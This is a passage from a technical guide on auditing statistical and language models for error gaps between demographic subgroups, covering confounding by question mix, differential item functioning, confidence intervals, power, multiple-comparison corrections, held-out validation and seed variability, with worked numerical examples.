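The overall gap of 24 points comes entirely from the mix of questions. Question 2's share of answers is 60 percentage points higher in group B than in group A, and its error rate is 40 points higher than question 1's (0.6 × 40 = 24). The mix can also reverse a gap. If the model's error rates for group B were 15% on question 1 and 55% on question 2, each would be 5 points lower than for group A, but group B's overall error rate would still be 47%, which is 19 points higher than group A's.

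Groups often answer different questions because some survey questions are follow-ups that only certain respondents get. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of Baltimore residents in which three questions about windows went only to people who had opened one in the past 24 hours. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to have opened a window, so these questions made up a larger share of their answers. The mix of questions can also differ between groups when a dataset combines several surveys, as OpinionQA does, or when some people drop out of a study early.

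To remove the effect, the auditor calculates each group's error rate on each question, then averages these rates using the same question weights for every group. With equal weights, both groups in the table have an error rate of 40%. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) scores simulated surveys similarly, comparing predicted and real answers for every combination of question and group before averaging.

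Questions also differ in how easy they are to guess. A random guess is wrong half the time on a yes/no question and 86% of the time on a question with seven options. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the survey with the fewest options per question (3.1 on average) had the smallest prediction errors, and the two with the most (seven on average) had the largest. An auditor should therefore report the number of options next to each question's error rate.

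### Why a question's number does not belong in a correlation matrix

The question number in Stępień and colleagues' matrix is only a label, so its correlations depend on the order of the questions. For example, if three questions with equally many answers have error rates of 20%, 40% and 60% and are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between question number and the error indicator is 0.33. Swapping the numbers of the last two questions reduces it to 0.17, and reversing the whole order makes it −0.33, although the model's errors haven't changed.

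A matrix can instead have a separate yes/no variable for each question, which is 1 if the row concerns that question and 0 otherwise. In the example, these variables have correlations of −0.29, 0 and 0.29 with the error indicator, however the questions are numbered. They would also have shown that the gap between groups A and B was false, because belonging to group B has a correlation of 0.6 with answering question 2.

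These variables can't show whether a group has unusually many errors on a particular question. For that, the auditor needs a table with a row for each group, a column for each question, and the error rate and number of answers in each cell. Even seven groups and six questions give 42 cells, so a few are likely to have high error rates by chance.

A regression can combine everything in one calculation:

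log-odds of an error = question effect + person effect + group effect + group-by-question effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of an error divided by the probability of a correct prediction. The question effect is high for questions whose answers are hard to predict for everyone, and the person effect is high for people whose answers are hard to predict in general. The group-by-question effect is any additional error for one group on one question. In the example with groups A and B, the regression would give zero for the last two effects.

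Person effects also account for each person appearing in several rows. But the auditor can't estimate an unconstrained effect for every person together with the group effect. A person's group is the same in every row, so the person effects could explain the whole gap. The usual solution is to assume that the person effects follow a normal distribution around their group's average.

### Differential item functioning

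Psychometricians, whose methods inspired FairTree, have tested for group-by-question effects for decades. They use the term differential item functioning (DIF) for a question that is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), Cleary and Hilton looked for interactions between race, socioeconomic level and test question in 1968, and Scheuneman defined an unbiased question in terms of equal ability in 1979.

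Suppose 180 native English speakers and 180 English learners take a mathematics test, and one question has a long text. To compare people of similar ability, the examiner divides them by their total score. The results for this question (invented for this example) are:

| Total score | Native speakers, correct answers | English learners, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 of 60 (40%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
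| High | 96 of 120 (80%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| All | 120 of 180 (67%) | 70 of 180 (39%) |

The overall difference of 28 points includes more than DIF, because more of the English learners had low scores. If learners had the same chance of answering correctly as native speakers with the same score, 53% would have done so, leaving a difference of 13 points. Psychologists call this kind of difference "impact" to distinguish it from DIF.

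The Mantel–Haenszel method compares the groups' odds, the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Among low scorers, the odds are 24/36 = 0.67 for native speakers and 30/90 = 0.33 for learners, a ratio of 2. Among high scorers they are 4 and 2, again a ratio of 2. The method combines the two levels as follows, dividing each product by the 180 people at that level:

common odds ratio = (24 × 90/180 + 96 × 20/180) / (36 × 30/180 + 24 × 40/180) = 22.7 / 11.3 = 2.0

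As *Are There Gender Differences in Emotion Comprehension?* explains, a ratio of 1 means no differential item functioning (DIF). Here the question is harder for learners than for native speakers with the same total score. Without matching the two groups on total score, the ratio would be 3.1, which exaggerates the problem.

A single ratio can miss a question that favours one group among low scorers and the other among high scorers. *Child development with the D-score* describes a regression that avoids this by predicting success from ability, group and their interaction. It gives the example of climbing stairs, which some children have less chance to practise than others with the same general ability. Because of this DIF, a model that predicts stair climbing from a child's other skills would tend to overestimate children who rarely see stairs.

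An auditor can also apply the method to the model's errors by replacing "answered correctly" with "the model predicted the answer correctly" and matching people by the model's accuracy on their other answers. This finds questions on which the model does worse for a group than its accuracy on their other answers would suggest. But if the model is 20 points less accurate for a group on every question, the matching removes the gap and no question stands out, so the auditor also needs to report the gap without matching. The matching is also crude when there are few questions. With six, each person has only five other answers, so the accuracy can take only six values.

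DIF can go in both directions within one test. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) describes an analysis of 520 students who took a 30-question physics test. Two questions were biased against men and one against women, all by a large amount, so their effects on the total score partly cancel.

A question with DIF is not necessarily unfair. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) stresses that DIF shows only an association between group and performance. If boys do better than girls of equal ability on a question about basketball, the cause may be familiarity with the game. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 English and mathematics questions. Many of the words they linked to DIF belonged to minor topics that the tests were meant to cover. Removing a question because one group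 knows less about such a topic would make the test less complete.

### Missing answers, new people and new questions

A survey model's measured accuracy also depends on whether the person, the question or neither is new to the model. Suh and colleagues tested all three cases with GEMS, the graph neural network they built for surveys. GEMS links each person to the answers they chose and to demographic groups such as "aged 18–29". To predict an answer, it compares the person's representation with that of each possible answer and picks the best match.

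They used three datasets from the United States: OpinionQA, Twin-2K (2,000 people and 150 questions on personality, economic preferences and other subjects) and a study in which 3,000 people answered 20 grammar and logic questions. The tests worked as follows:

- Missing answers: for 60% of the people, the model had 40% of their answers and predicted the rest.
- New people: the model had none of the answers from 60% of the people, only their background. In the grammar study, this meant how well they expected to do.
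- New questions: the model had no answers from anyone to 20% of the questions. A language model turned the text of each possible answer into numbers, and a formula fitted to the other questions converted these into the kind of representation GEMS uses.

The table gives the accuracy of the best version of GEMS, with the standard deviation across three random splits of the data:

| Dataset | Missing answers | New people | New questions | Random guessing |
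|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 57.0% ± 0.1 | 50.7% ± 0.1 | 50.1% ± 1.9 | 27.9% |
| Twin-2K | 66.6% ± 0.1 | 62.5% ± 0.2 | 60.4% ± 2.5 | 35.1% |
| Grammar and logic | 57.9% ± 0.1 | 57.1% ± 0.3 | 52.5% ± 3.9 | 20.0% |

The best fine-tuned language models scored within a point of GEMS on missing answers and new people. On new questions they were 0.5 to 1.7 points better, but results vary by 2 to 4 points from split to split, so these differences mean little.

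The spread is larger for new questions because each test contains far fewer questions than people. On OpinionQA, 60% of the people is about 11,400, while 20% of the questions is about 57. Suppose the model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points across people and also across questions. The standard deviation of the average would then be 12/√11,400 = 0.1 points for 11,400 people and 12/√57 = 1.6 points for 57 questions, close to the figures in the table. The published spreads are rough because they come from only three splits, and they are especially rough for the grammar study, where each test had just four questions.

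Likewise, in an audit, surveying another 10,000 people would make the estimate of a gap on the existing questions more precise, but would provide very little evidence about whether the gap also exists on other questions.

Suh and colleagues also checked whether GEMS and the best language model make the same mistakes. On missing answers in OpinionQA, both were right on 53.4% of the answers, both were wrong on 39.6%, and only one was right on the other 7%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 19%. The correlation between their errors is 0.86, although GEMS doesn't use the text of the questions. For new questions, the correlation is lower, at 0.59.

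On the existing questions, an auditor would therefore find nearly the same gaps between groups with either model. This suggests that most errors depend on the combination of person and question, not on the type of model. Some answers may be unpredictable from the available data, or both models may choose the most common answer among similar people. Replacing one model with the other would not help most of the people whose answers it predicts incorrectly.

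In Twin-2K, participants who answered the same question again gave the same answer 81.7% of the time. Toubia (2025) describes simulations in which a model's accuracy is divided by this figure. Doing the same for GEMS, which has 66.6% accuracy on missing answers, gives 82%.

A model's accuracy could exceed the 81.7% retest rate that Suh and colleagues treat as an upper limit. If someone answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, two of their answers will match with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time. The retest rate is still useful for comparing questions and groups, because any model will probably make more errors where people repeat their answers less often. Suh and colleagues had no retest rate for OpinionQA, so nobody can say how many of the shared errors were avoidable.

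### Predictions registered before the survey

A language model may have seen the results of a published survey during training. Bafna and colleagues avoided this by publishing their predictions in July 2026, before Baltimore residents had answered that year's survey. They used GPT-4.1 to simulate each of the 1,271 people who took the 2025 survey. The model received the person's background and answers to 258 questions, then answered 22 questions, most of which were not in the 2025 survey. In the 2026 survey, 1,161 people answered the same 22 questions.

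Since these were different people, there is no error indicator for individuals. Bafna and colleagues instead put the average answer to each question on a scale from 0 to 1 and checked whether the model ranked the 22 averages in the right order. The rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relationship. With only 22 questions, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.34 to 0.90. The correlation was 0.62 with the predictions exactly as registered, before the researchers corrected a coding error that had discarded valid answers to four questions.

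The correlation also depends on which questions are included. The survey repeated six questions about transport from 2025, and the simulated respondents just copied the answers they had been given. Including these six would have raised the correlation to 0.86. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so the model might have seen the results. Without those ten, the correlation was 0.80, so memorised results don't explain the success.

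The typical prediction was close, with a median error of 0.06, but the results for individual questions varied greatly. The last two columns give the difference between residents of the city and the surrounding county, in standard deviations:

| Question | Average, predicted | Average, observed | City minus county, predicted | City minus county, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with local businesses | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.65 | −0.48 |
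| How often people drive their own vehicle | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| How often people walk | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.38 | −0.49 |
| Where people would like to live in three years | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Where people would go if they moved | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Whether a window was open in the past 24 hours | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.02 | −0.14 |

The last four questions in the table account for half of the total error across all 22 questions. The five questions about transport had an average error of 0.10, but nearly all of it came from the question about walking. The model predicted that 85% of people walk a few times a week, while only 16% said they did. An average over the whole survey, or even over one topic, would hide how much of the error comes from a few questions.

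The walking question also shows that a model can be badly wrong about the answers to a question and still be roughly right about the difference between groups. For the two questions about moving, both the predicted answers and the predicted differences between groups were wrong. Bafna and colleagues think the largest errors occur where the answer depends on local conditions, such as someone's street or the housing market.

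The rank correlation between predicted and observed group differences was 0.88 for city versus county, 0.68 for Black versus white residents, 0.57 for full-time workers versus unemployed people, and 0.08 for conservatives versus liberals. To see how well any prediction could do, Bafna and colleagues randomly split the real respondents into halves and compared the rankings of group differences in the two halves. For political views, the correlation between halves was only 0.35, because conservatives and liberals gave similar answers to most of these questions. Survey noise may therefore explain much of the low correlation between predicted and observed political differences.

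The high correlations also don't mean that the model can identify the questions with the largest gaps. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the differences by size, ignoring direction, the correlation fell to 0.48 for city and county, −0.05 for race and 0.07 for employment. The predictions usually had the right direction but not the right size. The original correlations also depend partly on the direction of each question's scale, which is arbitrary, as question numbers are. Reversing a scale changes the sign of both the predicted and the observed difference, which moves the question in both rankings.

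Many of the predicted differences were too large. Averaged over the questions in the results, the difference between people in full-time work and unemployed people was 0.72 standard deviations in the simulation and 0.32 in the survey. This is partly because the simulated answers varied less, so the same difference amounts to more standard deviations. But *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Pew Research Center, 2026) also reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

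## Telling real gaps from chance

To judge whether a gap is real or due to chance, an auditor needs to know how many people it is based on and how many other gaps the audit examined.

### The margin of error

The usual 95% interval for an error rate p, measured on n people, is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

For the 100 rural people in the first section, whose error rate was 30%, the margin is 9 points. For a gap, the variances of the two error rates add up:

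gap ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The rural gap of 25 points has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.21/100 + 0.0475/900) = 9.1 points, so the true gap is probably between 16 and 34 points. The 900 other people contribute only about 2% of the variance, so narrowing the margin much would require data on more rural people.

This formula fails for very small groups. If a model is right about all six members of a group, the error rate and the margin are both zero, even though six people are too few to justify that certainty. An exact method finds the lowest true accuracy that could plausibly give this result. With a true accuracy of 54%, six correct predictions out of six would happen 0.54⁶ = 2.5% of the time, which is the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval. The model could therefore be hardly better than a coin toss, so a perfect score for a few Notre Dame students is weak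 evidence that it is accurate for them.

Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, present a toolbox for subgroup audits of medical imaging models that uses the Wilson interval for proportions:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For three errors among ten people, it gives 11% to 60%.

Some performance measures also change with a group's size or composition. The expected calibration error averages the absolute differences between predicted and actual risk, so chance differences can't cancel out, and a model that is equally well calibrated for everyone will look worse in a small group. Accuracy depends on how common the condition is. When Sutariya and Petersen audited a model that detects malignant skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, but ROC AUC did not. They attribute the accuracy differences mainly to how often each subgroup's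 lesions were malignant.

### How many people an audit needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, two equally large groups with error rates p₁ and p₂ (average p̄) each need

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Error rates | Gap | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 35% | 5 points | 1,377 |
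| 30% and 40% | 10 points | 356 |
| 30% and 50% | 20 points | 93 |
| 30% and 70% | 40 points | 24 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people. A subgroup can be smaller if the comparison group is large. Detecting a 40% error rate in a subgroup against 30% for everyone else takes about 170 subgroup members if the comparison group is so large that its error rate is practically known. It takes more if the auditor adjusts for an overlapping group or if the members' errors are correlated.

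Some groups are too small for any error rate to be statistically significant. If the overall error rate is 50%, a model will be wrong about all four members of a group with no real gap 6% of the time, so even an error rate of 100% isn't significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) covers decisions rather than errors and calculates, for each group size, the smallest share of negative decisions that would be significant evidence of a disadvantage.

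Whether an audit detects a real gap depends on the subgroup's size and the choice of test. In an experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), the method certified a planted gap of 15 points in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. In Debelak's simulations, the version of FairTree that reshuffles the data had almost no power to detect biases of 0.15 to 0.2, while the faster fluctuation test detected them fairly often.

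### Many comparisons

The Notre Dame audit's seven groups and six questions make 42 comparisons. If no real gaps exist, testing each comparison at the 5% level will produce about two false alarms on average. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴² ≈ 88%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, here 0.05/42 = 0.0012. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at 5% or less, but detecting a difference between 40% and 30% now takes about 760 people per group instead of 356. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Sutariya and Petersen use, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/42, the next with 0.05/41 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

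The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported gaps that are false. It ranks the p-values and gives each a limit equal to the chosen rate times its rank divided by the number of comparisons. It then finds the last p-value within its limit and reports every gap up to that rank. Here are both methods for five invented p-values, the smallest of 42:

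| Rank | p-value | Holm–Bonferroni limit (5%) | Benjamini–Hochberg limit (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0012 | 0.0048 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0013 | 0.0071 |
| 4 | 0.0090 | 0.0013 | 0.0095 |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0013 | 0.0119 |

Without a correction, the auditor would report all five gaps. The auditor would report only one with Holm–Bonferroni, and four with Benjamini–Hochberg if no larger p-value is within its own limit.

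An auditor can also make fewer comparisons. Comparing every pair among 20 subgroups takes 190 tests, while comparing each subgroup with one reference group takes 20. Sutariya and Petersen, for example, compare women under 25 with people who are neither female nor under 25. This comparison leaves out older women and young men, so it doesn't measure the gap between women under 25 and everyone else.

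All these corrections must count every error rate the auditor looked at, including those never formally tested. If an auditor looks through 42 error rates and then tests only the most striking one, the correction must account for 42 comparisons.

### Why the worst subgroup looks worse than it is

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 30% in each of 42 separate subgroups of 50 people. The measured rates will vary by chance, and the highest will average about 44%. An auditor who picks out that subgroup will see a gap of about 14 points, although the model is no less accurate there than in the other subgroups. In a new sample of that subgroup's members, the expected error rate is 30%.

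Even when some gaps are real, the measured gap of the worst subgroup is usually too large. A subgroup can rank worst because its true error rate is high, because chance raised its measured error rate in this sample, or both. The central mistake is to choose a subgroup and measure its gap on the same data.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested whether a language model's errors on 115 questions about long documents were related to 34 properties of the questions. In the first half of the data, 20 properties had error-rate gaps of at least 10 points in either direction. But with 57 questions, a property that splits them evenly and has no effect would show such a gap nearly half the time. Only one of the 20, having many names and similar phrases, passed a stricter threshold based on chance. The error rate was 36 points lower for questions with this property,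 but in the other half of the data, the difference was only 5 points.

Choosing cases by their errors can also make a correction look better than it is. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) examined a model that scores how well a sentence answers a question. They selected the cases that a simple predictor based only on surface features, such as word overlap with the question, got wrong. They then subtracted the part of the model's score that such features explain. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.88 on the selected cases but lowered it from 0.93 to 0.84 on all cases. The surface features were misleading on the selected cases by definition, so removing their influence was likely to help there.

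### Checking on held-out data

The simplest remedy is to divide the data before the search:

1. Search one part for subgroups, in any way.
2. Write down the rule for each subgroup to be checked, the direction of its gap and the test.
3. Apply the rules unchanged to the other part, and correct only for the number of subgroups checked there.

If a search through 100,000 combinations produces three candidates, and the auditor tests only those three on held-out data, the auditor needs to correct for only three tests. But the held-out data can be used this way only once. If the auditor changes a rule after seeing the result and tests it again on the same people, those people's data has become part of the search.

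Holding out half of the 100 rural people would widen the margin of error for their rate from 9 to 13 percentage points. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) compares holding out data with using the same data twice, in simulations of treatment effects. All the methods looked for subgroups among 1,000 people. The "honest" methods then measured the effects on 500 other people, and their estimates were less precise because they used fewer people. Bayesian methods that used the same data twice generally worked well, but only if their models suited the data.

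Another approach uses all the data and corrects for the selection afterwards. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) does this for clinical trials. The method estimates the effect in every candidate subgroup and selects one, then repeats the selection many times after random changes to the estimates. Each round changes all the estimates together, so those for overlapping subgroups change in similar ways. The repetitions yield a corrected estimate for the selected subgroup and an interval that accounts for the selection.

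### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Cherian and Candès take a different route. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), they calculate margins wide enough for all the groups in a collection at the same time. An auditor can then look at the results, pick any group in the collection and still rely on its margin. The method uses the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by resampling the existing data:

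1. Calculate every group's gap on data that the model wasn't trained on.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from these data, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
3. Recalculate every gap and record the largest change in any group, after scaling the changes to account for group size.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value t that the largest change exceeds in only 5% of the samples.
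5. Use t to set every group's margin.

In the version they recommend, the margin for groups above a minimum size (1% of the data in their experiments) is

margin = t × standard deviation of the error indicator / √(group's share of the data)

The margin for a group with 4% of the data is 2.5 times as wide as the margin for a group with 25%. Below the minimum size, halving a group's size quadruples its margin, so the method is of little use for very small groups.

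Overlapping groups don't widen the margins as much as separate ones would, because their gaps rise and fall together in the new samples. This is also why the collection can be infinite, such as all possible age ranges, as long as the rules that define the groups aren't too flexible. Mathematicians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of people that the rules can divide in every possible way. Age ranges can pick out either, both or neither of two people, but can't pick out the youngest and oldest of three without the one in between, so their VC dimension is 2.

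Cherian and Candès tested the method on simulated data with 55 overlapping groups, aiming for all the bounds to hold in 90% of trials. They also counted how many of the groups with an average squared error below 0.5 the method could certify as such:

| Cases in the audit | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which all bounds held | 84% | 81% | 84.5% | 88.5% | 88% |
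| Qualifying groups certified | 15% | 27% | 43% | 61% | 74% |

The guarantee applies to large samples. With 400 cases or fewer, the bounds failed more often than intended. Without the adjustment for group size, the method certified only 38% of the qualifying groups, even with 1,600 cases.

They flag groups with large gaps using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which gives a weaker guarantee, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. In records of 6,781 defendants, they looked for groups whose false positive rate under the COMPAS risk score was more than 5 points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. The method flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25. Among Black defendants, it traced the higher rate to the younger ones. In a check on census data, the share of false flags was well below 10% at every sample size.

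The flagging method requires a finite list of groups. If the collection of groups is infinite, Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data, using one part to find groups, for example with a decision tree, and the other to test them.

### Decoy attributes

JANUS, the method of Repantis and colleagues, combines held-out data with decoys, which are attributes that can't have any real connection to the errors. The auditor makes a decoy by shuffling the values of a real yes/no attribute among the cases. The decoy has as many "yes" cases as the original, so its gap shows what chance can produce in groups of that size.

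JANUS calculates the gaps of all the real attributes and decoys in the first half of the data, then estimates the share of false findings for each possible threshold:

estimated false share = (real attributes / decoys) × decoys above threshold / real attributes above threshold

Suppose there are 10 real attributes and 200 decoys, and 6 real attributes and 8 decoys have gaps above 25 points in either direction. The estimate is (10/200) × 8/6 = 0.07. JANUS uses the lowest threshold with an estimate of 0.10 or less. It then reports an attribute only if its gap in the held-out half has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

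One test of JANUS used Claude Haiku 4.5 and 160 questions that required finding a project's code in a set of tables. Some questions needed one look-up and others needed three. The model got 65% of the three-look-up questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this gap, which was 67 percentage points in the first half of the data and 48 in the second. It also confirmed five other gaps, but four of them involved combinations of attributes that included needing three look-ups, so they largely repeat the same finding.

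JANUS confirmed no subgroups on two public benchmarks, MuSiQue (150 questions) and LongBench v2 (115 questions). SliceLine returned subgroups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, although it searched a different set of combinations.

To measure false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that no attribute could have a real connection to them. The table shows how often each method still confirmed at least one gap, with the same held-out check for both:

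| Audit | Attributes | JANUS | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table look-ups | 10 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 8.5% | 1.4% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2 because it used only 100 decoys for 41 attributes. If none of the attributes matters, the largest of the 141 gaps will belong to an attribute rather than a decoy about 29% of the time (41/141). No decoy has a larger gap in those cases, so the estimated false share is zero. In a second run of this test, using 1,000 decoys reduced false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%.

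Decoys had no advantage over the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in these tests. At a false discovery rate of 10%, both methods confirmed the same six gaps in the table look-ups and none on the benchmarks. The main benefit of JANUS may be that it is easy to explain.

### Looking at results as they come in

Auditors of language models often choose test cases one at a time, follow up any sign of weakness and stop when they have seen enough. This invalidates ordinary significance tests, because an auditor who recalculates a p-value after every case will eventually get one below 5%, even if the model has no weakness.

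*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) treats the audit as a series of bets against the claim that the model meets a target accuracy in every subgroup above a minimum size. Suppose the target is 80% and the auditor suspects that the accuracy in some subgroup is only 60%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each error multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the true accuracy is 80%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average.

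The probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every case, switch subgroups and stop at any time. Nine errors in 20 cases would bring the stake to 2⁹ × 0.75¹¹ = 21.6, which is past 20. A stake of 20 or more shows that the model fails the target somewhere, but not exactly which subgroup is worst or how low its accuracy is.

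Zhou and colleagues applied the method to a language model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the type of information. An automated auditor that wasn't given the types still learned to pick mostly cases from those with low agreement. In simulations with a planted weakness, an auditor given the location of the weakness needed only 15 to 25 cases to detect it.

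### Audits that find nothing

A non-significant result doesn't show that the gap is zero. In simulations of audits the size of those by Repantis and colleagues, JANUS confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. For JANUS to confirm a gap 80% of the time, the gap had to be about 36 points for the table look-ups and MuSiQue, and 46 points for LongBench v2. The audits of the two benchmarks, which found no significant gaps, could therefore have missed large ones.

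The search strategy matters too. Zhou and colleagues also tested auditing strategies fixed in advance, and models with planted weaknesses often passed these audits. Those results were formally correct, because passing means only that the strategy used didn't find a problem.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, studied such failures by planting known disparities in artificial patient data. They created 16 prediction tasks, such as diabetes and sepsis, with 12,000 patients and 15 attributes in each, and generated every task three times. They measured the gap between two groups as the difference in detection rates or false alarm rates, whichever was larger. For each attribute, they also calculated the smallest gap that the audit could detect with 80% power:

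smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / patients with the condition in the smallest group)

| Attribute | Largest gap between groups | Smallest detectable gap | Tasks with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 51 points | 29 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 points | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
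| Sex | 3 points | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

Race had a larger gap than food security but was significant in fewer tasks, because its smallest group had only about nine patients with the condition. The result for age could mean that there is no disparity or that the groups were too small to show one. For 12 of the 15 attributes, the observed gap was smaller than the detectable gap, but seven of those 12 were still significant in all 16 tasks, so the formula is only a rough guide. It probably underestimates what the test can detect because it accounts for only the smallest group, while the test can also find gaps between larger ones.

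Roy and colleagues also tested a diagnostic for identifying the cause of a disparity. In some datasets, they changed medical measurements for a disadvantaged group so that the model would misjudge its risk. In others, they falsified about 40% of uninsured patients' recorded outcomes. The diagnostic replaces the suspect measurements with typical values from another group and checks how much the predictions change. It also compares how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes. It correctly identified the situation in all 144 cases, including those without a planted disparity.

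They then broke the diagnostic's assumptions one at a time. When both causes were present, it identified only the model in 21 of 48 runs and only the recorded outcomes in the other 27, because it can return just one answer. When it received the wrong measurements to check, it reported no material disparity in 36 of 48 runs and identified the recorded outcomes as the cause in the other 12. Nothing in its output indicated that the measurements were wrong. An audit report should therefore state which measurements the auditor checked and why, and the smallest gap the audit could have detected.

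*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling a gap in a small subgroup "unresolved" if the test can't confirm it. The auditor can collect more data or merge similar groups. If neither is possible, other evidence may help, such as which features the model uses and how the organisation makes its decisions.

### Running the audit again

The intervals so far describe how results would vary with a different sample of people, but not with different random choices in training and auditing, which depend on a number called the seed. Roy and colleagues used the artificial patient data to test a monitor that raises an alarm when a gap grows over time. At its middle setting, the monitor detected 40 of 48 planted changes and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from datasets generated with one of the three seeds, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An auditor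 who had used only one seed could have concluded that the monitor never raises false alarms.

Tomar measured this effect in audits that compare several methods for making a model fairer and recommend one. When two audits had all the demographic labels and differed only in the seed, their recommendations differed 53.8% of the time. The seed also affected which people were in the sample, so this figure measures the effect of rerunning the whole audit, not just of retraining the model. Hiding some or all of the labels from the methods changed the recommendation less often, 37.3% of the time, so this result doesn't show that missing labels make audits unreliable.

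The combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy also changed with the seed. It differed in 58.4% of the comparisons between two runs of the untreated model. An auditor who repeats an audit may therefore find a different worst-off group.

A seed baseline can also reveal a selection effect. Some group is always hit hardest, so a large drop in that group can arise by chance. One method lowered accuracy in the hardest-hit group by 7.6 points more than in the whole population, but the same comparison between two runs of the untreated model already gave a gap of 5.6 points.

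Tomar proposes that audits of this kind report nine things:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| What the audit compared | Every method it could have recommended |
| | The rule for choosing among them, including how it breaks ties |
| | Which methods made identical predictions |
| How to judge the results | How much the same figures change with another seed |
| | How many demographic labels were available |
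| | Whether labels were missing at random or more often for some groups |
| Who is affected | Gaps for combinations of attributes, next to those for single attributes |
| | Accuracy in the worst-off group, next to overall accuracy |
| | Which group is worst off, and how often this changes with the seed |

The item about identical predictions prevents an audit from counting a switch between identical models as a changed recommendation. Without any demographic labels, three of the five methods produced the same model, and the audit picked one alphabetically by name. Counting the three as one reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 60.2% to 43.7%.

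New York City's Local Law 144 already requires some of these items. Audits of automated hiring tools must publish results for combinations of sex and ethnicity, along with the number of people whose category is unknown. Tomar knows of no existing standard that covers identical predictions, the seed baseline or changes in the worst-off group. The seed baseline requires running the audit at least once more, but no additional demographic data.

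## What a confirmed gap means and what to do about it

A gap confirmed on held-out data can have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, more training data can help if the training set had too few people from the group, but not if the model was trained on a biased outcome.

### Four causes of a gap

Some groups' outcomes are harder to predict. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) used census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Outside managerial jobs, 26% of men and 9% of women earned that much, so always predicting "no" would be wrong nearly three times as often for men. By one of their estimates, even the best possible model would misclassify 10% to 19% of all men and 4% to 7% of all women.

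The model may also lack information that matters for the group. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that the AUC of a widely used American credit score was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed the gap. Differences in their credit files, such as fewer loans and shorter histories, explained about half of the gap.

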